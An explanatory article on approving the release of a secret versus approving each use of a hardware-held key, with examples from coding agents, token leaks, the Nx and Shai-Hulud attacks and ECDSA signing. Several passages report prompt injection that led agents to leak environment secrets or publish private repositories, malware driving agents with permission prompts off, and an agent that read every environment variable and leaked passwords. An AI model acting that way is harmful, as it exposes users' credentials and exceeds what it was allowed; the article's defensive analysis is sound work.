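# Approving the release of a secret versus approving each use of a key

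## What is the difference between approving a release and approving a use?

A credential is anything a program presents to a service to show that it may act for someone, such as a password, an API key or a signature made with a cryptographic key. Many systems that handle credentials require a person to approve before the program can go on, by giving a fingerprint, typing a PIN or touching a button. Under release gating, this approval lets software receive a secret in plain text. Under per-use gating, it permits one operation by a key, and software receives only the result.

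The prompts for the two kinds of approval can look much alike. The distinction is older than AI agents (programs driven by a language model that run commands and call services for a user), but it matters more with agents because they keep working, often unwatched, after the person has given approval.

### A token and a login

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to open a pull request on GitHub. The agent needs a personal access token, a long string that GitHub accepts in place of a password. The developer keeps the token in 1Password, a password manager with a command-line tool called `op`. The agent runs `op read` with a reference to the stored item, and a fingerprint prompt appears. When the developer touches the sensor, the command prints the token into the agent's shell. In 1Password's documentation, the example output is a single line of plain text beginning with `ghp_`. The command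 can also write the token to a file, according to 1Password's reference page, *read*.

The developer approved more than that one token. According to 1Password, the prompt shows the name of the account and the program asking for access, such as the terminal application iTerm2, but not the individual secret. Approval opens a session for that terminal, which ends after ten minutes without use or after twelve hours, whichever comes first. On macOS and Linux, the session also covers sub-shells, which are additional command interpreters that a program starts in the same window. Windows requires separate authorisation for sub-shells.

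The agent now has the token itself, so it can call GitHub any number of times without asking anyone, until the token expires or someone revokes it. While the session lasts, it can also run `op read` for other items in the same account without asking. 1Password confirms that later commands in the window need no further authorisation, and advises users to be careful about which scripts and plugins they run there.

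Some people load a token before they need it. In *Terminal integration touch id prompt frequency*, forum user andybrown described a shell start-up file that runs `op read` and puts a GitHub token into an environment variable. Every new terminal window then triggers a Touch ID prompt, and every program the user starts from that window inherits the token.

A narrower prompt would help with part of this. In a 1Password Community thread, a staff member restated a customer's argument that the session should close after each command because, on a compromised device, the ten-minute session exposes every secret in the account, while a one-command session would expose only the value retrieved. 1Password's integration with Anthropic's Claude already has a more specific prompt, which lists the requested items, lets the user swap or refuse them, and releases the chosen ones to that agent session until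 it ends. Both designs reduce what one approval releases, but the user still doesn't approve each thing the software does with an item afterwards.

Suppose the same agent has to log in to a server over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, and the developer's SSH key is kept on a security key, a small USB device that follows the FIDO authentication standards. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, has supported these devices since version 8.2. When the agent runs `ssh`, the login stops at a line beginning "Confirm user presence", as Ubuntu's *Two factor authentication with U2F/FIDO* shows. The developer touches the device, the device produces a signature, and the server accepts the connection.

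Here the developer approved one signature for one login. The agent received that signature and an open connection, but not the key. OpenSSH (2020) explains in the release notes for version 8.2 that the file on disk holds only a key handle, which identifies the key to use, while the private key is on the device and nobody can export it. An agent that reads or copies the file can't use it without the device.

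It can still use the open connection to run any command the developer's account on that server allows, and nobody has to touch anything again until the connection closes. It cannot log in again, whether tomorrow or from another machine, without another touch.

### What the service checks, and what the device checks

GitHub's token is a bearer credential, which means the service accepts it from any holder without requiring proof of their identity or location. A program has to send the token to use it, so the program must have a copy.

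SSH key login instead uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The user's private key makes signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. The server stores only the public key. Each login has a fresh random value, called a challenge, and the user's side returns a signature that covers it. A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key just now, and an old signature won't work for the next login because the challenge will be different. The private key never has to be sent, so it can stay in hardware.

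Using a key pair does not guarantee that the private key stays where it is stored. Users can keep SSH private keys in 1Password too, and `op read` prints one in OpenSSH's file format just as it prints a GitHub token. Software then holds the private key in the clear, and anyone who has the text can make signatures with it indefinitely.

*User Presence vs User Verification*, by the security key maker Yubico, also distinguishes two strengths of approval. A presence check, typically a touch, establishes that someone is at the device now, but it could be anybody in the room. User verification establishes that the person is the enrolled user, by PIN, fingerprint or face. Yubico adds that "authorization gesture", a common phrase in writing about web logins, can mean either one. On a security key with a fingerprint reader, a single touch does both, which probably adds to the confusion.

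In the two cases above, the weaker arrangement has the stronger check on the person. Releasing the GitHub token requires a fingerprint, which verifies the user. Using the SSH key requires only a touch to show that someone is present, and a passing colleague could supply it. Yet the agent ends up with a reusable secret in the token case and only a signature it cannot reuse in the SSH case. Better biometrics would not change that. For developers who want both user verification and single-use signatures, OpenSSH (2020) added a `verify-required` option in August 2020, which creates a key that needs a PIN before each authentication.

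Where the check takes place matters more than its strength. Yubico says that software cannot control the touch sensor on its keys. 1Password's prompt is software on the user's computer, and the company lists as an accepted risk that a macOS application with accessibility permissions may be able to bypass it. A program with administrator rights may also access the accounts without authorisation while the 1Password app is unlocked.

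### Whose rights the agent has

A coding agent that a developer starts from a terminal normally runs with the developer's own rights, like any other program. It can read the developer's files and environment variables and run the developer's commands, including `op` and `ssh`. Unless it runs in a sandbox or under a separate account, its requests look the same as the developer's own.

On Linux, for example, 1Password's command-line tool reaches the desktop app through a socket (a local communication channel) that belongs to the user, and any process the user starts can connect to it. The app then checks that the program at the other end is the genuine command-line tool. An agent that runs the genuine tool passes that check, as it should, because people want coding agents to run their tools.

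1Password ties the session to a terminal, which it identifies by its system name and start time. An agent should therefore trigger a new prompt if it opens its own terminal, but not if it works in sub-shells of a window where the developer approved something five minutes ago. Few users will know which of these their agent does.

### Two properties that PKCS #11 keeps apart

Nobody can export the SSH key in the example, and each signature needs a touch. Either protection can exist without the other, although people often speak of "hardware-backed" keys as though the two came together.

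PKCS #11, the common programming interface to hardware keys, makes this difference especially clear because it gives each property its own attribute, a yes-or-no setting on the key. OASIS (2020), the standards consortium behind it, describes it as a platform-independent interface to cryptographic tokens such as hardware security modules and smart cards. ("Token" here means the device, not an API token.) OASIS (2026) kept the current version, 3.2, open for public review until 17 May. Minto (2026) told the technical committee in mid-July that it had become an OASIS Standard, in *Help Us Promote the OASIS PKCS #11 Press Release Out Today*.

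`CKA_EXTRACTABLE` controls whether a key can be exported. The April 2025 draft of OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (2025) defines it as true if the key is extractable and "can be wrapped", which means that the device may output the key encrypted under another key. If it is false, the secret parts of the key cannot leave the device, either wrapped or in plain text. `CKA_SENSITIVE` blocks only plain-text output, so a key that is both sensitive and extractable can still leave in wrapped form. `CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE` is true if export has never been enabled for the key, which matters because disabling export does not remove copies made earlier.

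If a key's `CKA_ALWAYS_AUTHENTICATE` attribute is true, the user has to approve each use of the key, meaning each cryptographic operation such as signing or decrypting, by supplying the PIN. The attribute is false by default, which lets a program log in to the device once and then request signatures until it logs out.

With the attribute switched on, the program must supply the PIN for each signature. It calls `C_SignInit` to begin a signature with the chosen key, then immediately calls `C_Login` with the PIN and a special user type, `CKU_CONTEXT_SPECIFIC`. If the PIN is right, the key stays authenticated until this one operation succeeds or fails. The program then calls `C_Sign` to get the signature, and it must repeat all three calls for another. If it calls `C_Sign` without a successful login, the device returns an error instead of a signature. Repeated wrong attempts may lock the PIN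 and log the user out.

Cryptsoft's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, an older edition of the text, already had the same attributes, default and procedure.

The attribute requires a PIN at each use, but that doesn't ensure that a person approves each use. Unless the device has its own keypad, the calling program supplies the PIN, so a program that has stored it can re-authenticate a thousand times with nobody in the room. An agent that finds the PIN in a configuration file can in effect approve its own requests. A touch sensor prevents this because it doesn't rely on a value that a program can store.

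Put together, the two properties give four combinations. SSH keys can illustrate all of them.

| | No approval at each use | Approval at each use |
|---|---|---|
| **Software can get the private key** | Key file with an empty passphrase | Key file whose passphrase the user types at each login |
| **The private key cannot leave the hardware** | Key on a security key, with the touch requirement switched off | Key on a security key, with the default touch |

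"Per-use gating in hardware" means the bottom right cell and no other.

The top row describes ordinary SSH keys. OpenSSH's *ssh-keygen* (2025), the manual for the program that creates them, describes storing the private key in a file with a passphrase that may be empty. A passphrase protects the file on the disk, but typing it decrypts the key into a program's memory. The approval in the top right cell is therefore a release, and nothing forces the software to repeat it at each login. Anyone who has both the file and the passphrase can use the key without the repeated prompt. PKCS #11 allows a clearer example of the same weakness. If both attributes are true for a key, the device demands a PIN before every signature but may also output the key in wrapped form.

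The bottom left cell is easier to mistake for full protection. OpenSSH lets a user create a key on a security key with the option `no-touch-required`, if the device supports it. By default, the server still checks that a touch authorised the signature. An administrator can turn that check off in the server's configuration, or the user can turn it off for a single key in `authorized_keys`, the file that lists the public keys an account accepts. Automated jobs are one reason to do this. The private key is still as hard to steal as any other on the device, but an agent on the same computer can request a signature at any time while the device is plugged in. Keys in a computer's built-in security chip can also end up in this cell, depending on how the software that created them set them up.

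A fingerprint check can control the release of a GitHub token, but not each use of it. GitHub checks the token by receiving it, so some program has to hold the value to use it, and the fingerprint check can only delay when that program gets it.

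## Why does a presence check stop protecting a secret once an agent has it?

The touch or fingerprint that releases a GitHub token is a matter between the user and the password manager. GitHub takes no part in it and cannot tell whether it happened. The argument against release gating follows from this:

1. The check runs when software reads the secret from its store.
2. The service checks only the secret.
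3. A copy of the secret is the same as the original.
4. So anyone who has a copy can use it, and no later use meets the check.

### How well the argument holds up

A password manager can repeat its presence check at every read, and 1Password does ask again once a session has ended. But an agent that already has the token has no reason to read it again. A careful program could discard the token after each request and read it again for the next, triggering a prompt each time, though nothing outside the program makes it do so.

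The service checks a little more than the secret. GitHub also refuses expired or revoked tokens, requests outside the token's permissions, and users who have sent too many requests. Some organisations accept requests only from their own network addresses. None of these checks requires a person at the keyboard, and a program on the developer's own laptop passes the address check. The exception is a token bound to a key, which is no longer a bearer credential. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposal for giving agents keys held in hardware, mentions one such scheme, DPoP, in which a stolen token is useless without a private key that the client holds.

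Copies of a token are identical, but the requests that carry them can differ. In *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the cloud security company Wiz analysed a 2025 theft of developers' tokens. It found that the thief had connected through Tor, an anonymising network, using a Python script whose requests included the version number of the software library that sent them. Investigators can search logs for such traces afterwards, but the traces did not stop GitHub from accepting the requests.

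The argument applies only to secrets that software has already read. While a token stays in a locked vault, neither malware that searches the disk nor someone who steals the laptop will find it. After the first read, the token is only as safe as its least safe copy, and coding agents make copies in many places.

### Where a released token goes

A conventional application confines a secret to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes, as *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out. But a coding agent frequently starts other programs and sends much of what they print to another company's servers.

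Suppose the token is in an environment variable, as it is for the 1Password user whose shell start-up file loads a token. A process normally passes a copy of all its environment variables to any process it starts, so the token passes from the shell to the agent, and then to every compiler, test runner and package manager the agent starts. A package manager may also run installation scripts that strangers wrote. Ganesan notes that the agent's own safeguards do not observe what these subprocesses do.

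Each of these processes also has the value in its memory. On Linux, a program can normally read the environment variables that any other process run by the same user started with. If the system's settings allow it, a debugger can read the rest of the process's memory. Deleting the variable in one shell doesn't remove it from programs that are already running.

Copies in files last longer. Many projects keep their keys in a file named `.env`, and an agent that only needs a key's name will read its value too. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series that also promotes its own sandbox, describes how the value can then end up in a generated configuration file, a test or a commit, because nothing distinguishes it from the placeholder that should be there.

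Approval prompts can create such copies too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs an unfamiliar shell command, and the user can tell it not to ask about that command again. According to Anthropic's documentation, it saves these standing approvals in `.claude/settings.local.json`. The security company Lakera found that the file contains the exact command, including any key in the command. If the developer publishes the project, the published package may include this file. Lakera searched about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, and found the file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Thirty-three of the files contained live credentials. Another firm, Apiiro, later found 1,122 secrets in these settings files and 1,160 more in Git history, shared settings and saved agent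 transcripts, as reported in InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026).

When an agent runs a command, it adds whatever the command prints to the model's context, the text that the model works from. A debugging line in the code can put a key there by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. They found 1,708 security issues in 520 skills, and debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the issues.

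That is a share of the problems, though, and gives little idea of how common they are. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) gives a lower estimate for another registry, ClawHub. An automated search flagged 2,511 skills, about 5% of the registry, as possibly printing a credential. Among the 433 with the clearest signs, the researchers confirmed only 22 leaks. A random sample of 100 from the others contained six, which suggests about 125 more, for a total of roughly 0.3% of all skills on ClawHub. Chen and colleagues confirmed 352 leaks in 17,022 skills, or about 2%, but they ran the skills, which also catches secrets that appear only at run time. By either estimate, few published skills print a key by mistake, but an agent that runs `op read` prints one every time because the command is meant to do that.

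As it works, the agent sends the transcript to the model, which usually runs on its provider's servers. Sonar, which sells a tool for detecting secrets, points out that a key in a prompt can stay in the logs of the provider and any gateway in between after the developer has replaced it. Retention policies can also change. Axios reported in *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) that when Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping user data from them for 30 days, although several enterprise customers had zero-retention agreements.

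An agent can leak a secret even without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the computer's environment variables instead, and leaked live passwords.

### A planted key in Grok Build

For *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the researcher cereblab (2026) put an invented API key and database password into a `.env` file and ran Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI (also called SpaceXAI), through a proxy that recorded its traffic. When the agent read the file, it sent both values unaltered to xAI in the request to the model. It also uploaded an archive of the session containing both values to xAI's storage.

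Grok Build also uploaded files separately from its requests to the model, whether or not the agent had read them. When cereblab told it to reply "OK" and open no files, it still uploaded the whole repository with its history. The recorded upload contained a marked file that the agent had never opened. With a 12-gigabyte repository, the requests to the model totaled 192 kilobytes, and 5.1 gigabytes had gone to storage when cereblab stopped recording.

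The experiment has limits, which cereblab lists. It does not show that xAI trained on the data. The planted values did not look like real keys, so a filter that recognises key formats might have caught real ones. The `.env` file was also part of the Git repository, and cereblab did not test a file that Git was set to ignore.

After publication, xAI turned off the upload server-side, and Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. Axios noted that developers may still have to replace any keys in those repositories, since someone may have seen them before any deletion.

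### Out of the transcript but still in the environment

The transcript is only one part of the agent's environment, which is everything the agent's processes can read. Some tools protect only the transcript. 1Password's `op run` lets the agent write a command with a reference in place of the secret. The tool looks up the secret and runs the command as a subprocess, with the secret in its environment variables. The model receives the reference and the command's output.

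| How the value arrives | Is it in the transcript? | Can the agent's processes read it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs `op read` | Yes | Yes |
| The user loads it into a variable before starting the agent | Only if a command prints it | Yes |
| A tool injects it into one subprocess | Only if the subprocess prints it | Yes, while the subprocess runs |

Injection prevents many accidents, because a model that has never seen a key can't paste it into a test file. But the agent chooses which command to run, and that command can print its variables, write them to disk or send them to another server. Tools can mask the secret where it appears in the output, but a command can encode it first, and masking doesn't stop a command from writing the secret to a file or sending it over the network.

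An agent might print its variables for an innocent reason, such as finding out why a login fails, or because of prompt injection, where it follows instructions planted in material it reads. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists public web pages and documents as typical places for such instructions. Ganesan describes a 2026 incident in which a crafted pull-request title alone made several coding agents leak the secrets in their environment. A malicious package inside the subprocess can read the variable directly, without involving the model.

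Keeping the credential out of the environment altogether requires a broker, a process outside the agent's reach that holds the credential and makes the requests that need it.

### One touch and 40,000 requests

Suppose a developer touches the sensor at 09:00 to let an agent read a personal access token, then revokes the token at 17:00. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* gives a limit of 5,000 requests an hour for a user with such a token, so the agent could make up to 8 × 5,000 = 40,000 requests after that one touch. At that rate, approving each request separately would require a touch every 0.72 seconds for eight hours.

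The 40,000 figure is a maximum, because all of a user's tokens share the same limit of 5,000 requests an hour, and a thief who has copied a token competes with the agent for them. GitHub also limits requests that create content to about 500 an hour, so at most 4,000 of the 40,000 could post comments or open issues. However, the 5,000 limit covers only GitHub's main programming interface, and a second one, GraphQL, has a separate allowance.

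Rate limits exist to keep the service available, and an attacker can do a great deal of harm well within them.

### The Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool for JavaScript, on npm. The code ran as soon as someone installed the package. It searched the machine for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, API keys in environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that it then published the results in a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, rather than sending them to the attackers' own server.

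GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of them still valid at the time, in 1,079 of these repositories. People often quote 1,079 as the number of machines, as GitGuardian's own summary does, but one machine could produce several repositories. Wiz put the number of users with leaked secrets at more than 1,700.

Two days later, the attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to rename private repositories and make them public. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. One organisation had more than 700 exposed. Even at two requests per repository, exposing 700 takes less than a third of the requests one user's token can send in an hour. A token that a developer had unlocked with a fingerprint that morning and left in a variable was as useful to the attackers as one stored in a plain text file.

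The malware also looked for installed coding agents, ran them with permission prompts switched off, and told them to list files that might contain secrets. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among the 20,000 files the attackers obtained this way. Ordinary code that read variables and tokens caused most of the damage.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud automated the next step as well. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* links it to the tokens stolen through Nx. Kurmi's (2025) early analysis of the code, *ctrl/tinycolor and 40+ NPM Packages Compromised*, describes how the worm ran TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding secrets, on each infected machine and collected npm tokens, GitHub tokens and keys for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It then published infected versions of other packages the victim maintained, and anyone who installed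 those could become the next victim.

The worm spread by logging in to npm as the developer and compromised over 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. A second version appeared in November and compromised 796 packages with a combined total of more than 20 million weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). Once the worm had a token that could publish, it could publish the next release without anyone present.

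Far more secrets leak without any malware. GitGuardian found about 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub repositories in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Docker cites the same research as showing that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the average rate. Some of that difference may come from the kind of project, since code that calls AI services needs keys. Ganesan cites 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to services, of which 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian also found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, so an agent working on a company's own code will often come across credentials that nobody released to it.

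### Shorter lifetimes, narrower permissions and faster revocation

Security teams have well-established ways to limit the damage from a stolen token, often by a lot, but none of them requires a person to approve the next request made with it.

A token that expires after an hour would reduce the 40,000 requests in the example to 5,000, and it would have been useless to the Nx attackers two days later. Even a very short lifetime allows many requests, because software is fast. GitHub allows up to 900 simple read requests a minute to a single endpoint (the address for one kind of request), so a token that lasts five minutes can still be used for 4,500.

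The agent also needs a new token when the old one expires. If it can get one without a person, whatever it uses to get it is the long-lived secret, and a thief will take that instead. If every renewal needs a touch, the user approves each release, but the agent can use the token unsupervised until the next renewal. For each approval to cover only one use, a token would have to work for a single request, and GitHub's personal access tokens work for many. Many agent tools don't yet use tokens that expire. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access that can issue expiring tokens.

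Narrow permissions work best when the task is small. In a 2025 case that Ganesan describes, a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents, because one token covered everything the user could reach. A token for the public repository alone would have prevented that. Narrow permissions help less against the Shai-Hulud worm, which used publishing tokens for their intended purpose of publishing packages. A token limited to a single package would have confined the worm to that package, but the worm could still have published an infected version without anyone present.

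Revocation depends on someone noticing the theft. Wiz warned more than 50 large organisations about the Nx leak, and the vast majority said it was the first they had heard of it. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub took down the repositories with the leaked secrets, and almost 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, which cut the share to about 5%. Over 40% of the stolen npm tokens were still valid when Wiz published its analysis.

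Developers often delete the file that contained a secret but forget to revoke the secret, according to GitGuardian. Sonar cites a 2025 Verizon report that put the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository at 94 days. At 5,000 requests an hour, someone with the secret could make more than 11 million requests in that time. GitHub's bulk revocation took only a few days, but by then the attackers had already made thousands of private repositories public, and revoking the tokens could not remove any copies people had made.

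## How does a key sign a request without leaving the hardware?

A security key is a small computer with its own processor and storage. It accepts a short list of commands, and none of them outputs a private key in usable form, though some FIDO features output other secrets. To get a signature, a program sends data to the device, which calculates the signature and returns only the result.

Two standards describe the process, and both call the device an authenticator. The Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP) covers the messages between the computer and the device. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that writes it, published version 2.3 in February. WebAuthn covers how a web page requests a signature and what the website must check. W3C, the web standards body, adopted the current version, *Web Authentication* (2026), in August. An ordinary SSH login uses CTAP without WebAuthn.

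### Creating and registering the key

To create an SSH key on a security key, the developer runs `ssh-keygen -t ecdsa-sk`. According to Yubico's *Securing SSH Authentication with FIDO2 Security Keys*, Mac users need to install OpenSSH separately because Apple's build cannot use security keys.

The program asks the device for a new key pair and passes it an application name, normally `ssh:`, and a random challenge. The device then waits for a touch. Software cannot waive the touch during key creation, because under CTAP a request to create a key without a presence check must fail. After the touch, the device generates the pair and returns the public key, a key handle and some flags.

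The device can keep the private key in its own storage, which makes it a resident key. Space for these is limited. The example YubiKey in *OpenSSH + FIDO workshop* (Alvarez and Hills, 2026) had room for 98 more. By default, OpenSSH creates a non-resident key, which doesn't require the device to store anything. The device can encrypt the private key so that only it can decrypt the result, and hand out the ciphertext as the key handle. Every signing request must then include the handle. In another common design, described by OpenSSH, the device recalculates the private key from the handle and a small secret unique to that device.

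In the encrypted design, the private key leaves the hardware in encrypted form, and only that hardware can decrypt it. Such a key is "non-exportable" in the sense that the hardware will not output it in usable form.

`ssh-keygen` writes the handle to a file such as `id_ecdsa_sk`, in place of the private key it would store for an ordinary SSH key. Logging in with a non-resident key requires both this file and the device. If the key is resident, someone who has the device and its PIN can recover the handle on another computer by running `ssh-keygen -K`. This is convenient for a developer with a new laptop, but the OpenBSD Handbook warns that it makes theft of the device more serious. According to Alvarez and Hills, the device locks after eight wrong PINs.

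The developer then registers the public key by adding it to the server's `authorized_keys` file or pasting it into a settings page on GitHub. The registered line contains the key type, the public key and the application name, but no proof that the private key is in hardware.

The device can supply such proof when it creates the key, through a signature called an attestation that identifies the device's model. OpenSSH doesn't save the attestation by default, for privacy reasons, since it can reveal the manufacturer and production batch. An organisation can ask for it before approving a key. Without it, the server depends on whoever registered the key, because the authenticator could be an ordinary program that reports a touch that never happened. W3C explicitly allows authenticators to be software.

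### The ECDSA equation

Most security keys sign with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which the US standards agency NIST defines in its Digital Signature Standard. ECDSA uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. A computer can do this quickly even for enormous numbers, but nobody has published a practical way for conventional computers to work out the number from the starting point and the result.

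A signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*:

*r* = the *x*-coordinate of *kG*, mod *n*

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

The symbols mean the following:

- *G* is a fixed point on the curve that everyone uses.
- *n* is the number of different points that multiplying *G* can produce. "Mod *n*" means taking the remainder after division by *n*. On P-256, the usual curve for security keys, *n* is close to 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.
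- *d* is the private key, a whole number from 1 to *n* − 1. The public key is the point *Q* = *dG*.
- *z* is a hash of the data being signed, treated as a number. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data, and any change to the data gives a different one.
- *k* is a secret random number from 1 to *n* − 1, which the device picks afresh for every signature.
- *k*⁻¹ is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by *k* and divided by *n*.

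To check a signature, the server calculates the point (*s*⁻¹*z*)*G* + (*s*⁻¹*r*)*Q* and accepts the signature if the point's *x*-coordinate, mod *n*, equals *r*. Since *Q* is *dG*, this point is *s*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*)*G*, which equals *kG* by the equation for *s*. The server gets the same point as the device without learning *k* or *d*.

### Why the random number matters

Someone who sees a signature knows *r*, *s* and *z*, but the equation for *s* still has two unknowns, *k* and *d*. For practically any guess at *d*, some value of *k* makes the equation true, so the equation alone isn't enough to find *d*. They could check a guess at *d* against the public key, or a guess at *k* against *r*, but there are far too many values to try, and calculating either number directly would mean reversing the multiplication of a point.

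This protection disappears if the device uses the same *k* for two different messages. Both signatures then have the same *r*, so anyone who compares them can see what happened. Subtracting one equation from the other removes *d* and leaves

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂) mod *n*

and the private key follows:

*d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁) / *r* mod *n*

For example, on a tiny curve with *n* = 19, suppose the private key *d* is 3 and the device uses *k* = 5 twice, which gives *r* = 9 both times. The inverse of 5 is 4, because 5 × 4 = 20, which is one more than 19. For a message whose hash is 2, *s* is 4 × (2 + 27) = 116, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 19. For a message whose hash is 12, *s* is 4 × (12 + 27) = 156, which leaves 4. An attacker who sees the signatures (9, 2) and (9, 4) calculates *k* = (12 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 5. In the equation for the first signature, 9*d* must then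 leave a remainder of 2 × 5 − 2 = 8, so *d* is 3, because 9 × 3 = 27 = 19 + 8.

With the private key, the attacker can sign anything from any computer and set the flag that reports a touch. Pornin, who wrote a specification for avoiding the problem, notes that attackers may be able to exploit even a slight bias in how a device picks *k*, without an exact repeat. He adds that good random numbers can be hard to produce on small devices such as smart cards. His alternative is to calculate *k* from the private key and the message, so that a different message gives a different *k*. Ed25519, the other signature algorithm that OpenSSH supports on security keys, also works this way.

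A program that collects a million signatures from a correctly built device is no closer to learning the private key. But the user has to trust that the manufacturer made the device securely generate *k*, the secret number used in each signature.

### What the device signs in an SSH login

In SSH, the fresh value for a signature comes from the setup of the encrypted connection, to which both sides contribute. SSH has no separate message for a challenge, though guides to using it with security keys, including Yubico's, usually say that the server sends one.

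*The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes how the two sides of a connection compute a session identifier. Each side sends 16 random bytes, then picks a secret random number and sends a value calculated from it. The two sides use these to derive a shared secret. Both then hash the opening messages, the server's public key, the exchanged values and the shared secret together to get this identifier, which is unique to the connection. Because each side adds its own random bytes, neither can fully determine the result.

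The login itself then goes as follows, according to Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol*:

1. The client sends the developer's public key and asks whether the server would accept it. This avoids asking for a touch for a key the server would reject anyway.
2. The server answers yes and repeats the public key.
3. The client puts together a message with the session identifier, the user name, the requested service, the public key and a few fixed values.
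4. The client sends the device a hash of this message, along with the application name `ssh:` and the key handle.

The device doesn't sign the hash alone. It signs 69 bytes, some of which it supplies itself:

| Part | Length in bytes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the application name, `ssh:` | 32 | The device hashes the name that the client sent |
| Flags | 1 | The device |
| Counter | 4 | The device |
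| Hash of the login message | 32 | The client |

ECDSA hashes these 69 bytes once more to get *z*.

The device receives only a hash of the login message, which doesn't show which server or account the login is for. The application name doesn't identify the server either, since SSH keys normally use `ssh:` for every server. So even a security key with a screen could not show the developer where the signature will go.

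### The touch, the flags and the counter

The device looks up the key and confirms that it belongs to the application name in the request. It then waits for a touch, typically flashing a light as a prompt. CTAP requires the device to allow at least ten seconds for the touch and recommends thirty. If nobody touches the device in that time, it returns an error instead of a signature.

If someone does, the device records the touch in the flags byte and signs. It also clears its own record of the touch, so the next request for a touch-approved signature needs another touch. A device that uses NFC, the short-range radio in contactless cards, may have no button. In that case, placing the device on the reader counts as the touch. That permission covers a single request and expires after two minutes, so a key left on a reader doesn't keep approving signatures.

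The flags byte has one bit for user presence and another for user verification:

| Presence | Verification | Value of the byte | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The device signed without checking for anyone |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Someone touched the device |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | The device verified the user but did not check for a touch |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | The device did both |

The two bits are separate partly because the user types a PIN on the computer, which passes it to the device. As with PKCS #11, the computer could send a stored PIN instead, so the FIDO Alliance does not count a PIN sent over USB as evidence that anyone is present. A fingerprint reader on the device itself can both verify the user and show that they are present.

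The signature covers the flags, so if software on the computer changes a 0 to a 1 on the way to the server, the signature will no longer match.

The counter goes up with every signature and can help a service detect a copied key. If a thief copies a key when its counter is at 40 and the owner then logs in, the service records 41. When the thief logs in with the copy, it also sends 41, so the number hasn't increased. W3C treats this as a warning rather than proof, since a faulty device or two logins that arrive out of order can look the same. Some devices leave the counter at zero. OpenSSH says the check can be done "at scale", and it only works if the service stores the last value.

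### What the server checks, and why an old signature fails

The client sends the server the signature, the flags and the counter. The server rebuilds the 69 bytes itself, using the application name from the registered key and the session identifier from its own side of the connection. It then checks that:

- the account accepts this public key,
- the signature is valid for the rebuilt bytes,
- the presence bit is 1, unless an administrator or the user has exempted the key,
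- the verification bit is 1, if the server or the key's entry requires it.

Suppose an agent saves a signature from a login on Monday and sends it again on Tuesday. Tuesday's connection has a new session identifier, so the server builds different bytes to check the signature against, and the old signature doesn't match them. The agent cannot make the new connection reuse Monday's identifier, because the server contributes new random values each time.

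The same mechanism stops a dishonest server from reusing a signature on another server. If a developer logs in to an attacker's server, the attacker receives a valid signature for that connection. To log in elsewhere as the developer, the attacker would need another connection with the same session identifier, and the identifier depends on each server's public key and random values.

A signature therefore opens one connection, and what a program can do through that connection is a separate matter.

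### How a web login differs

On the web, the service does send an explicit challenge. The page passes it to the browser, which creates a short record called the client data. This contains the challenge, the type of operation and the origin (the address of the requesting site, such as `https://github.com`). The browser fills in the origin itself, and the page cannot change it.

The browser sends the device the key's domain and a hash of the client data. The device then signs 69 bytes in the same layout as for SSH, with the site's domain in place of `ssh:`. The website checks the challenge, the origin, the domain, the flags and the signature.

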